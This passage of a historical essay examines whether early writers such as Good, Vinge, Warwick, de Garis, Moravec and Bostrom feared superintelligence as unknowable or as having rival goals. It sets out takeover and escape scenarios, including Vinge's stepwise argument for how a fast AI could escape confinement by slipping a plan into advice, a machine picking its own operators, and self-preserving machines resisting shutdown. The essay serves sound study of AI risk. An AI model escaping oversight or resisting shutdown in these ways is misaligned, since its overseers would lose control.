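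Wiener used his tales to warn about exactly this, and "serving human beings" is the kind of wish that a literal-minded genie could spoil. Jack Williamson had already written such a story in his novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog also lists. Its machines are ordered to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They interfere in every part of human life and lobotomize anyone who resists.

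In 1962 Good worried that machines might come into conflict with one another. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, Good thought, the two machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. This could lead to world government, but it is unclear how much the United Nations would control if the machines made such decisions themselves.

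By 1965 the requirement had become that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who cite the 1965 paper nearly always also leave out its opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Somebody had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more, and Good proposed valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he warned that "the sign is uncertain", so the machine might instead cause a loss of that size, and he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant.

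Good's condition requires the machine to be docile before anyone can control it, because he expected people to learn the method of control from the machine itself. Until they controlled it, they would have only its assurance that the method works, and a machine that wanted to escape could recommend a flawed one. Its docility would therefore have to come from its training or from luck.

Good also hints at the fear of unknowable minds in the same paper. He believed that his theory of the brain would explain only part of the first machine's behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He sounds more curious than frightened, and the principles he means are engineering principles.

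Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subservient, but by 1970 Good no longer trusted it. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators and advise paying them well. It could choose older men who would not mind losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. A reader can follow every step of this plan. Good concluded that we must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians". In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he also called for an association to deal with the dangers.

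His fear is therefore mainly about goals. Most of it would have gone if he had been assured that the machine aimed to serve human beings, in a sense they would accept. Following the machine's thoughts would have helped him catch a scheming machine early, but not one that had already chosen its own guards. He thought a machine's goals might differ from ours and that people should prevent this, but he gave no argument that they would differ.

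One of Good's darker thoughts in 1970 was about consciousness rather than goals or understanding. If the machines took over, humans died out and the machines were not conscious, their society would continue in a complex and interesting way, but no one would be there to find it interesting. Good put the value of such a "zombie world" at zero. He thought this better than many human societies, in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery, and whose value he considered negative.

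In 1982 Good asked how anyone could design an ethical machine when philosophers had failed to solve their problems in 2,500 years. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This has the same difficulty as docility, because people would be seeking moral guidance from a machine they had not yet made ethical, and they might have no independent way to check its answers. Even with a correct answer, they would know only what the machine ought to do, and would still need a way to give it the goal of doing so.

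## What did Vinge fear?

In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's condition that the machine must be docile, but it did not reassure him. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

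This complaint is about power, since a rabbit has no say in what people do, whether or not it understands them. But Vinge is best known for a different claim, that nobody can foresee what will happen once superhuman intelligence exists. He made the two claims within a few lines of each other, so a reader may easily assume that he feared the new minds because they were unknowable.

### The wall across the future

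Vinge first made his claim about foresight in January 1983, in what he called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own. SF Dictionary reproduces his prediction that when this happens, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". He was just as firm in a 1995 interview in *Wired* magazine. Elon University, in its records of early predictions, quotes him as saying that the reason for the word "singularity" is that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

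Vinge had already built a mystery around the idea in a group of stories he wrote between 1984 and 1986. As Stewart Brand (1999) describes them in *The Singularity*, a few people sit out a stretch of history inside devices called "bobbles" and emerge to find everyone else gone. They piece together the last years before the disappearance, when innovations that used to take years were arriving in months and then in days, until the record stops. The survivors need new models to explain what happened, and those models are "beyond our intelligence".

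In 1993 Vinge wrote that writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to work out in detail what technology might do, may have been the first to feel the problem. They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and even an empire spanning a few planets seemed to lie beyond it.

Vinge was mostly making two of the four claims that "unknowable" can stand for, the one about outcomes and the one about understanding. He said little about whether humans could know the new minds' goals. The writers' trouble is good evidence that detailed forecasts had become hard, but weaker evidence that no forecast is possible. A novelist needs characters, a plot and details of daily life. Someone who can't supply these for the year 2300 might still be right that its inhabitants will use a great deal of energy. Some of the difficulty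 also comes from speed. Vinge expected developments that people had thought were "a million years" away to arrive within a century, which would make the future harder for a novelist to imagine even if nobody in it were smarter than we are.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge had a better argument, which distinguished weak superhumanity, which only thinks faster than humans, from strong superhumanity, which also thinks better. A weakly superhuman mind running at a million times human speed would get through more than four centuries of thought in an afternoon, and Vinge expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he used the example of a dog. A dog's mind running at a million times its normal speed would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that this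 "doggy living" would produce any human insight. He allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

People would struggle to understand each kind of mind for a different reason. They could follow the thoughts of a weakly superhuman mind, since a human might have had any of them, but only long after it had acted. Wiener had worried about the same delay. If a strongly superhuman mind is to us as we are to dogs, more time would not help us understand it. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the best guesses about the new era would come from thinking about the strong kind.

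The example shows only that a dog cannot reach human insights by itself. It is poor evidence about whether a lesser mind could grasp an insight that a greater one explained, because nobody can explain much to a dog.

Vinge had described an opaque wall, but he still said a good deal about what lay behind it. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self might grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He concluded that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them.

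Vinge's reasoning suggests that our ideas about blame and debt would be hard to apply to minds that can merge. This is a more modest claim than the phrase suggests, which sounds like a warning that the new minds will have no morals or that nobody will be able to judge them. Our ideas about blame and debt depend on the person who did the harm and the person who suffered it remaining separate. If one mind robs another and the two merge the next day, it is unclear who owes what to whom. Vinge thought some notions of ethics would still apply, perhaps including rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them, and he expected research to improve our understanding of these.

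Vinge was troubled by the loss of a lasting self. He wrote that the new era would be essentially strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". Even if everything goes well and people become immortal, a mind that stays the same size will look more like a repeating tape loop than a person after a few thousand years, so it has to grow. When it has become great enough and looks back, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Good intentions would not remove this worry, and understanding probably would not either, because a person could follow every step of the change and still mind disappearing. Like Turing's fear of being surpassed, this is neither a fear of unknowability nor quite a fear of different goals.

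### What humans do to animals

Vinge thought the new era could bring the physical extinction of the human race, but that this might not be the scariest possibility. He drew an analogy to how humans treat animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible, but expected there would still be plenty of work for automation of about human ability, such as running devices or handling the lower functions of larger minds. Some of these human equivalents might do nothing but process digital signals, and would be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. Though perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, they might be the closest thing left to what we call human.

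Vinge kept this picture for years. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he listed our treatment of animals under "nightmare analogies" and thought it very likely that plenty of unpleasant jobs would remain for "critters of about human intelligence".

The larger minds in this picture use whatever suits their work, including humans, without hating them. Understanding these minds would not protect humans, just as a pig that understood the farmer perfectly would still go to slaughter, and would probably be less happy in the meantime. By the two test questions, this is a fear of different goals, made worse by a great difference in power.

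Vinge used the comparison with animals to show both how far the new era would be from anything in human experience and how the new minds might treat us, without separating the two points. But a mind being hard to understand does not explain why it would be cruel. A dog presumably understands no more of a household's finances than a pig does of a farm's, yet people treat dogs much better because they want different things from them.

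Power matters because it removes the other reasons to treat people well. Vinge repeated the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's remark that, given everything the technology could do, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. They would not need new or alien goals to do so. In 1998 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford suggested that the transcendent minds would still depend on the rest of us for physical power. Vinge disagreed, because he thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

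Vinge did consider one reason superintelligences might be kind anyway. He remembered Good proposing a "Meta-Golden Rule" sometime in the 1960s, which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He could not find the source, and most of his friends did not believe in the rule, because its game-theoretic payoff is "so hard to articulate". Following the ordinary golden rule often benefits you, since a neighbour can return a favour or an injury. A superintelligence would have little to gain or fear from humans, so it would need some other motive, such as the thought that it might one day meet something still greater. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and suggested that if humans could follow the rule, that might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is.

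Vinge had hoped that "intelligence amplification", his term for enhancing human minds with technology, would be safer than building a machine, since we would take part in the change ourselves. He came to doubt it. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge wrote that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to see competition as deadly, even though much of that deadliness may no longer be necessary. He added that a creature built from scratch might be far kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

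So a mind might be dangerous because it is too much like us. An enhanced human would have familiar motives, and we could understand what they did with their new power. The remark also rests on the assumption that a mind's kindness depends partly on its origin, so two superhuman minds might differ in kindness. Someone who believed that nothing could be known about such minds would have no grounds for this comparison.

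Vinge was right to hedge the remark with "might" and "possibly". A mind without our evolutionary history, such as the sand-counting machine, would lack our instinct for deadly competition, but it would also lack our affection for children and friends unless somebody put it there.

### The prisoner and the rules

If the danger comes from a machine's goals and power, people might try to confine it or restrict what it may do. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could surround superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them. Vinge regarded this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", and he thought these precautions would fail.

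His argument against physical confinement asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner. It runs roughly as follows:

1. You are shut in your house with only limited data access to the outside, where your masters are.
2. Your masters think a million times more slowly than you do. If one of them takes a minute to consider your message, you have almost two years to plan the next.
3. They keep you because they want your help, so they read your advice and sometimes act on it.
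4. Over years of your own time, you can devise "helpful advice" that will also, incidentally, set you free.
5. They will sooner or later take it.

Vinge left the third step implicit, but his argument depends on it. The shorter version for *Whole Earth Review*, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), says only that the prisoner could come up with a way to escape. That is less convincing, because thinking alone does not open a lock, and plenty of real prisoners have had years to think without escaping. The advice matters because it gives the prisoner influence over people who can open the lock. Masters who never acted on any advice might be safe, but the machine would be of no use to them.

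Drexler could reply that the risk depends largely on the kind of advice. If the masters allow only answers they can check, such as a proof or the factors of a number, it is much harder to hide an escape plan in them. Vinge did not discuss such restrictions, so his argument does not fully support his verdict that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He showed that speed gives the prisoner a large advantage, but not that it is always enough to escape.

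The argument does not need an unknowable mind. The prisoner is only weakly superhuman, and thinks as you or I would with more time. To escape, it only needs its masters to miss the hidden purpose of one piece of advice. Vinge could not have said what that advice would be, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not have said what its next move would be. But he was confident about the outcome, writing that there is "little doubt" the prisoner could get out.

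The argument needs a goal that the masters don't share, because a prisoner who is content to stay will not plan an escape. Vinge supplied this goal without mentioning it by putting the reader in the house, since almost any human would want to get out, though a machine might not mind staying. Bostrom's later argument about instrumental goals would give the machine a reason to escape, because freedom is useful for nearly any final goal, but Vinge did not offer that argument. The masters must also be slow, because they would notice the plan if they could follow every thought as it occurred.

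Rules built into the mind itself would avoid the problem of the locked house. Vinge's example was Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them. Every advance in automation brings an "economic, military, even artistic" advantage over competitors, so somebody would build the more able and more dangerous machine. A law against doing so would only ensure that someone else got it first, and Vinge thought this would be true even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

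This argument relies on ordinary human motives and doesn't depend on the machine being hard to understand. Different goals come in only at the end, to explain why the machine without rules is dangerous, since a machine that wanted what humans want would not need the rules.

The weakest step in Vinge's argument is the claim that restrictions make a machine less able. Some restrictions reduce ability very little, and some make a product more useful. Brakes restrict a car, for example, but a carmaker would not win customers by leaving them out. Vinge was thinking of rules that keep a mind from doing what it otherwise would. Good had asked for a machine whose own aim was to serve people, and it is less obvious that such an aim would make a machine less able.

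In his 1998 replies, Vinge described the competition at its worst. Two countries each run a military programme to build a superhuman intellect, and each believes that the first to succeed will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take very big chances. The tragedy is well under way before any superhuman mind exists, and Vinge wrote that it "might be a real extinction event".

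Just after dismissing the rules, Vinge described what it would be like if they worked. He asked readers to imagine a willing slave with a thousand times their capabilities, who could satisfy their every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. There would be, he wrote, "a new universe we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods". He called this dream wonderful, and added that one of his wishes might be to become a god himself.

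This is the inscrutable but kind machine from the table of four combinations, and Vinge was not afraid of it. He imagined that humans would never understand the new universe, but he was content to live there as long as its gods were benevolent. If he had feared superintelligence mainly because it was unknowable, this case should have frightened him.

### Gods, bacteria and corporations

Vinge had recently written a novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), about gods who were not benevolent. In it, the limits on thought depend on where you are in the galaxy. According to EBSCO's summary, thought is impossible near the centre, and farther out is a Slow Zone where no information travels faster than light. Advanced civilizations live in the Beyond, and outside that is the Transcend, home to superhuman minds called Powers. Macmillan, the novel's publisher, describes these as gods "or creatures we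 easily confuse with gods". Vinge solves the problem of the opaque wall by making it a border in space, so that humans can have adventures on the near side.

The novel opens with a narrator who despairs of describing what is happening. SuperSummary's *A Fire Upon the Deep* quotes the line "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails". But the villain's motives are clear. Human researchers accidentally release an evil Power, known as the Perversion or the Blight, and it sets about conquest. Walton (2011), in *All right, one quest, but never another*, reads the book as "a fight of good against evil", a frame that Vinge said, a year after the novel came out, would not fit the new era.

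Lesser minds in the novel can work out some of what the Blight wants. In one message, correspondents report that it has stolen archives and murdered at least three other Powers, and that its search stopped suddenly, shortly before a human ship escaped. A fleet began to gather within hours. The correspondents have no idea how the Blight thinks, but they can see that it has been looking for something. Their reasoning resembles a method described on Arbital, in which an observer who cannot predict an agent's next action infers its goal from the results of its past actions, and then expects similar results in the future.

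The Blight may reflect what Vinge needed for a plot rather than what he expected, since a thriller needs a villain whom readers can follow. He said in 1998 that the novel's universe gave him a playing field for different possibilities. He also used it to illustrate a superhuman creation so strange that people would not recognise it as an intelligence. They might take it for a force of nature, like the zones, and he suggested that humans and superhumans might coexist in this way. In his own examples, then, people can guess the aims of the mind that is out to conquer them, but may be left alone by one they cannot recognise.

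By 1996 he had found a more hopeful comparison than our treatment of animals. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay for that year's British national science-fiction convention, Vinge (1996) argued that people fear evolution because they think of it as one creature succeeding at the expense of another, with the loser dying. Bacteria compete and consume one another, but they also exchange genetic material across a very wide range of types, and losers as well as winners often contribute to later solutions. Bacteria that cannot live in free oxygen lost the open surface of the Earth almost 2,000 million years ago and still survive in corners of it. Vinge compared the whole kingdom to a library of solutions in which "little is ever lost".

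His other model was the business corporation. Corporations also compete mainly through knowledge, and when one fails, nearly all its people survive and what they know remains useful elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, corporations can grow very large, merge and break up. Vinge imagined a worldwide system of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, with shifting boundaries between them. A huge mind might form to work on a very hard problem and later find it more efficient to break down into "smaller souls", some perhaps only of human size. The losers in any competition would continue to take part.

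In this essay, Vinge still held that the new era was in a sense "beyond human knowing", since the major players would be like gods compared to us. He granted that people who reason from our treatment of animals "have much to fear", but he thought bacteria and corporations would be much better models. His view of what humans could know had hardly changed since 1993, but he was noticeably less afraid because he had changed his view of how the new minds might behave. He still found the loss of a persistent self frightening, but he wrote that the new era need not be "a cruel world".

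Vinge's comparison with bacteria describes how superhuman minds might treat one another, and it is less comforting for anyone who stays outside the system. Bacteria that share genes freely among themselves can still kill the patient, and Vinge's own example of their skill was resistance to antibiotics. A human who had not joined the network could communicate with it only through speech and writing, which carry little information, and might not matter much in its exchanges.

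Vinge did not give up the darker possibilities. The hopeful idea had been present beside the nightmares from the start, since he wrote in 1993 that today's losers take on the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He attached the 1996 essay to his 1998 replies as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley, but in the same replies he wrote that the singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity". In the 2005 talk he listed the essay under "other analogies", after the animal analogies.

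### "Singularity" or "horizon"

The label "event horizon", which Vinge did not choose, has helped give him a reputation for saying that nobody could know anything. His 1983 comparison was with the centre of a black hole, which physicists call a singularity. The event horizon lies farther out. Brand quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future "would break down". An outside observer cannot see past the horizon, but the laws need not fail there.

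In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he had meant to convey by "singularity". The word also suggested to him a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. Under that second meaning, someone could still find the better description, although in his stories of the 1980s the better models were beyond human intelligence.

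The alternative came up on the Extropians list that September. On the 16th, Michael Lorrey, a member who was already writing about the "event horizon" of the singularity, argued that nobody would ever reach it. As people approached the horizon, they would become more intelligent and see farther, so it would recede. He compared this to an internet civilization that some people today would find incomprehensible but its members find normal.

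Vinge replied in a post of 19 September 1998. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the change as a horizon, and he liked that the word implies continuing change. But he preferred "singularity" because "horizon" sounded too much like earlier technical horizons, which the flexible human mind had managed to accommodate. He expected the difference this time to be more like the one between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

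His other reason was that a traveller who reaches a horizon is still the same traveller, and Vinge doubted that this would be true of us. One might say that a child is an enhanced four-cell embryo, he wrote, but the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong word for it. He also expected distributed systems of human or greater power to do "weird things" to the notion of a persistent identity. So he defended his term by appealing to the size of the change and his old worry about the self, as well as to the inability of outsiders to see in.

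Brand nevertheless used the phrase "event horizon" in August 1999, when he complained that people were treating whatever lay beyond it as "not just unknown, but unknowable". He thought this encouraged haste and made reckless behaviour look decisive. Yudkowsky used the phrase to name a school of thought in his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed Vinge as its only advocate and called its thesis the original meaning of "singularity".

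Yudkowsky attributed to the school both a strong claim of absolute unpredictability and a core claim, that technology which improves on human intelligence will create a future "weirder by far than most science fiction", different in kind from one with better gadgets. Vinge plainly believed the core claim. The strong claim matches what he told *Wired*, but his 1993 essay does not contain the Deep Blue argument that Yudkowsky attached to it. In the essay, Vinge argued from the rise of humans among the animals, the writers' difficulties and the nature of strong superhumanity. By 1998 he was ready to defend a milder version, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

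Later writers have kept the label but blurred the two fears again. According to LessWrong's *Event horizon thesis*, the result of superintelligence will be "alien and unpredictable" in a way that sets it apart from other technological advances. "Alien" could mean that we will not understand the result or that we will not like it. Arbital's term "Vingean uncertainty", which means being able to predict an outcome but not the moves that lead to it, is in some ways closer to the 1993 essay, since Vinge could predict what his prisoner would achieve but not how.

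## Did writers who expected machines to displace humans fear strange minds or rival ones?

Hans Moravec, Kevin Warwick and Hugo de Garis all thought machines could take over from humans as the dominant form of life. They wrote mostly about machines as rivals that would win because they were better at getting power and resources. In his 1998 replies, Vinge mentioned a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the Earth while "hardball competition" rules everywhere else. Of the three, only de Garis based much of his fear on the idea that humans could not understand the machines.

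### Warwick's dominant machines

Warwick argued that humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, so they must owe their dominance to intelligence. Machines will become more intelligent, he reasoned, so they will dominate instead. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article published the day after *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) told readers to be ready for "a life of slavery", with human farms and maybe human pets.

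A single clever individual did not worry him. If one were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, he joked, we could put it in concrete boots and slip it into the Thames. A network would be harder to get rid of. Without a physical means of acting on the world, it might get no further than running the banks and the stock exchange. But a country might give it command of missiles and pilotless fighters, and it might then decide to fire before the enemy did. Switching it off would leave the country very vulnerable. Vinge had likewise thought competition would defeat any rules built into the machines.

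The article does not explain what the machines would want. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, reports Warwick's view that the threat will come from machines that have a goal of self-preservation, either by design or through evolution. Cruise missiles are especially likely to be designed with some regard for their own survival. Networks that trade on the stock market might also acquire the goal, and they operate without human checks for the sake of speed.

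Self-preservation would explain why a machine resists being switched off, but not why it would farm people or hunt them for sport, which Andrew says the book also suggests. Here Warwick relied on how humans treat animals. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, quotes him as saying that we can't rely on robots being "nice and generous" when we are not so to less intelligent creatures. That is a good reason not to assume kindness but a poor one for expecting cruelty, since people farm animals for meat, which a machine has no obvious use for. A member of the Extropians list objected in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (1999) that machines were no more prone to villainy than people, and that history offers far more precedent for a human dictatorship treating its victims this way.

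Andrew also objected that Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes it close to a tautology that more intelligent machines will dominate. He added that a breakaway group of machines would have to defeat humans aided by loyal machines, so a takeover is less likely than comparing machines with the unaided human brain suggests.

Warwick accepted that machines might never think as humans do, but he did not fear them for that reason. He thought their differences from us would make them more intelligent. In 1995 he described the problem as a competition, saying that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power" on to their brains.

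### How selection could make machines selfish

Warwick's idea that machines might evolve a goal of self-preservation draws on a more general argument, which works even if every designer means well:

1. Machines copy themselves or build successors, which inherit most of their goals and habits.
2. Some copies differ from the original, through errors or deliberate experiments.
3. Some of these differences make a machine better at surviving, gathering resources or making further copies.
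4. Machines with those differences leave more copies, which inherit them.
5. Energy and materials are limited, so these machines gradually crowd out the rest.

After enough rounds of copying, most machines act to preserve and spread themselves, whatever the first designers intended. Suppose there are 1,000 machines, and 999 copy themselves only when asked, and nobody asks. The other one makes a copy every year, and so does each of its copies. After ten years there are 1,024 machines of the second kind, more than the 999 of the first.

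If the selection argument is right, superintelligent machines are partly knowable. We can expect the survivors to seek energy and materials and to resist destruction, even if we cannot understand their thoughts. Hanson argued in 1998 that humans could understand greater minds at least in a general way, but the selection argument does not depend on this claim.

The selection argument also differs from the claim that almost any goal is possible. It implies that some goals will spread and others will die out, while that claim doesn't imply which goals will be common. The selection argument assumes that an intelligent machine can be selfish, but it could be correct even if no intelligent machine could devote itself to counting sand.

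The argument from selection predicts behaviour better than final goals, because selection depends on what machines do, not why they do it. A machine whose final goal is to count sand, and which gathers resources to count for longer, might spread as fast as one that cares only about itself. Selection also produced humans, many of whom choose to have no children. The traits that selection favours also depend on the surroundings. Dogs, unlike wolves, survive largely by getting on with people. If people decide which machines to copy, selection will favour machines that please people or appear to.

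### De Garis and the artilect that changes itself

de Garis (1990), in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, used the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine that might become vastly more intelligent than we are. He accepted that people would build some intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he was worried about those clever enough to modify themselves. They would perform "Darwinian experiments", making random changes to their own structure and keeping the more successful results.

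But de Garis saw that it was hard to say how an artilect would decide which results were successful. A mind can judge changes to its lower levels by standards set at higher levels, but it has no higher standard for judging changes to its top level. He wrote that survivability is the measure of quality in biology, and that it is "just possible" that artilects would have no alternative.

This confuses a process with a goal. Animals do not judge their own mutations by whether they help survival; the badly adapted ones die. Selection could therefore favour artilects that are good at surviving even if no artilect chose survival as its standard. De Garis noticed a further difficulty. Selection requires eliminating failures, but an artilect that was in effect immortal might refuse to let its makers terminate it as a failed experiment. Every experiment would then add another permanent consumer of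 scarce resources. He thought artilects might limit their experiments, replace old versions with new ones, or move out into space.

The artilects' "moral circuits" might change so that they no longer felt sympathy for us. If materials ran short, they might then decide to remove the "hungriest" of the inferior species. De Garis pointed out that people have no qualms about killing mosquitoes or cattle. The artilects' motive is easy to understand, since they want materials that humans are using.

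De Garis also argues from complexity. He writes in his abstract that humans could never be sure of the artilects' attitudes, because artilects would have "unfathomable complexity" and might modify themselves. In the paper itself, he argues that only a greater intellect than ours could understand what a structural change would do to an artilect's brain, so we could only "sit back and observe" its effects on us. Even if people gave the first artilects a moral code like Asimov's laws, they could not count on later changes to preserve it.

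De Garis's artilect would be too complex to understand and would alter itself at random. Its complexity would keep people from inspecting each new version before trusting it, and its random changes would keep them from relying on its record.

He therefore had both fears. Knowing an artilect's present goals would not have reassured him, because they might change by the next year. But he was less consistent about what humans can know, because if survival becomes the artilects' standard, we know something important about what they will do. He even thought they would probably leave "this provincial little planet", perhaps to look for other ultraintelligences.

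De Garis wrote that what humans consider moral is "merely the result of our biological evolution". If so, a mind with a different history might have different morals, however intelligent it was. The remark could have supported a stronger claim, but he concluded only that humans could not be sure of the artilects' attitudes.

He expected people to disagree bitterly about whether to build artilects. "Terras" would want humans to remain dominant, while "Cosmists" would want to let the artilects evolve freely, and he foresaw a military conflict between the two groups. The Cosmists might emigrate to a distant planet and build their artilects there, but he warned that the artilects could come back.

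### Moravec's heirs

Moravec was close to being a Cosmist. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted a world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and said this was "not oblivion". He argued that culture had so far depended on human bodies to carry it. Our DNA would be "out of a job" once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because they would then carry on the culture without us.

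Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described how machines would displace humans, starting on Earth. Robots would do every job better and more cheaply than people, so fully automated companies would take over industry. Humans would tax the companies and live on the proceeds, in a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole species. Humans would keep control because only they could vote.

At this stage, the machines want what people have built them to want. Moravec wrote that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination, but that a robot "can be constructed to enjoy the role". Immensely powerful reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, while much simpler modules would define which outcomes were desirable. If people put an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into the simpler modules, the company would have no desire to cheat, though it might find creative interpretations that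 people would have to correct. Moravec also allowed that an accident or human malice could produce a rogue with "superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", and he evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

Selection operates here too, but through customers, because only companies that appeal to them earn enough to survive. Yet Moravec expected these companies to learn human psychology so well that they would steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

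In Moravec's scenario, high taxes on dangerous facilities push companies to move their research into space, and when a parent company fails, its space division is left without supervision. The division's built-in laws rarely apply there, and they matter less as it redesigns itself without direction from voters. Moravec called such machines "Exes", along with humans who had given up their legal standing on Earth to become machines. He thought neighbours would probably consume Exes that fell behind and reuse their matter, energy and useful thoughts. He expected this to happen routinely to humans who left Earth too late.

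Moravec thought that Darwinian selection would remain "the final arbiter" even among superintelligences, because they would see the future only dimly, especially where it involved minds more complex than their own. He expected each Ex to keep a "constitution" of principles that it rarely altered and deliberately did not question. The more effective constitutions would slowly spread, serving as both the DNA and the moral code of the new world.

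He did not expect that code to be savage. Exes would live for a very long time and remember billions of others, so a trustworthy one would find trading partners far more easily than a cheat. He also thought war would be rare, because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces", as he told the science-fiction writer Charles Platt in a 1995 interview for *Wired*, published in Platt's article *Superhumanism*. But a good reputation matters most among those with something to trade, and humans might have very little.

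Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want to use the Earth, and that humanity would not last long after that. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far beyond human comprehension that people would not understand what was happening to them. When Platt called this outcome humanity's demise, Moravec answered, "But I don't consider it a demise". He thought the machines would be interested in humans for the same reason people are interested in the origins of life, and might re-create humans in simulations.

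Moravec's calm depended on seeing the machines as our children and heirs. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that they would "share our goals and values". His own account of selection makes this hard to believe in the long run. In a passage that is apparently his, the email message *Re: Moravec article available* argues that our heritage will slowly mutate into forms that could have been reached from many starting points. The results would be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves", so it would ultimately make no difference whether humans join the machines or leave them to carry on alone.

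If that is right, any values we give the machines will eventually disappear unless competition favours those values. Moravec concluded that we should embrace the change, since we cannot prevent it. Someone who cares about those values might instead conclude that we should avoid starting the competition. Parents expect their children to differ from them and outlive them, but do not usually expect their children to destroy them.

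### Bostrom's selfish machines

Bostrom (1999) judged the same process very differently in *RE: Posthuman mind control*, a February 1999 reply to Billy Brown. Brown doubted that people could permanently set the values of a mind able to improve itself. He thought such a mind would find conflicts and gaps in its values, as thoughtful people do, and revise them.

Bostrom replied that we do not deliberately change our fundamental values, except in one special case he had discussed earlier. We revise our other values by the standard of more fundamental ones, and we may change our minds about how best to serve those that are fundamental. A machine could adopt completely alien methods of making decisions and still ultimately care about the same things. De Garis had started from the same puzzle, that a mind has no higher standard by which to judge its highest one. He inferred that survival might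 serve as that standard, whereas Bostrom inferred that a mind would have no reason to change its highest values.

Brown then argued that if the machines ended up with a morality we disliked, it would be because our own values naturally led there, and he asked whether we had a right to expect more. Bostrom said that depended on how it happened. If selection pressures produced AIs with "selfish values that are indifferent to human welfare", and these AIs annihilated humanity and took its resources, his answer was "emphatically NO, we have a right to expect more".

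His warning is consistent with his view that minds keep their fundamental values. Selection can change the values of a population even if no member changes its own, as when the self-copying machine and its descendants came to outnumber the other 999. A designer who gave one machine perfectly stable, kind values would still have to worry about its competitors.

Bostrom stated the danger as a conditional and did not estimate how likely it was. He thought that confinement or close monitoring should be adequate for machines of about human intelligence, and that danger would come only from "seriously superhuman malicious intellects". "Malicious" is an odd word, because the machines in his example are indifferent to us and want our resources.

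## Why did critics in 1998 reject the claim that superintelligence is unknowable?

Before 1998, critics of Vinge's singularity argument mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind. The thirteen commenters in Hanson's symposium worried less about that. Vinge noted in his replies that they most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The critics thought Vinge had declared superintelligence a closed subject when people could still find things out about it. Several of them looked forward to superintelligence, so they were not objecting that he was too gloomy. Hanson, an economist, had asked for their comments, and in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) he told the Extropians list on 17 August that the comments were online and that Vinge would answer by 1 September. Yudkowsky, who gave his first allegiance to the singularity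 rather than to humanity, sided with Vinge on this point, writing that he could not model what came after it.

### Goldfish, computers and insects

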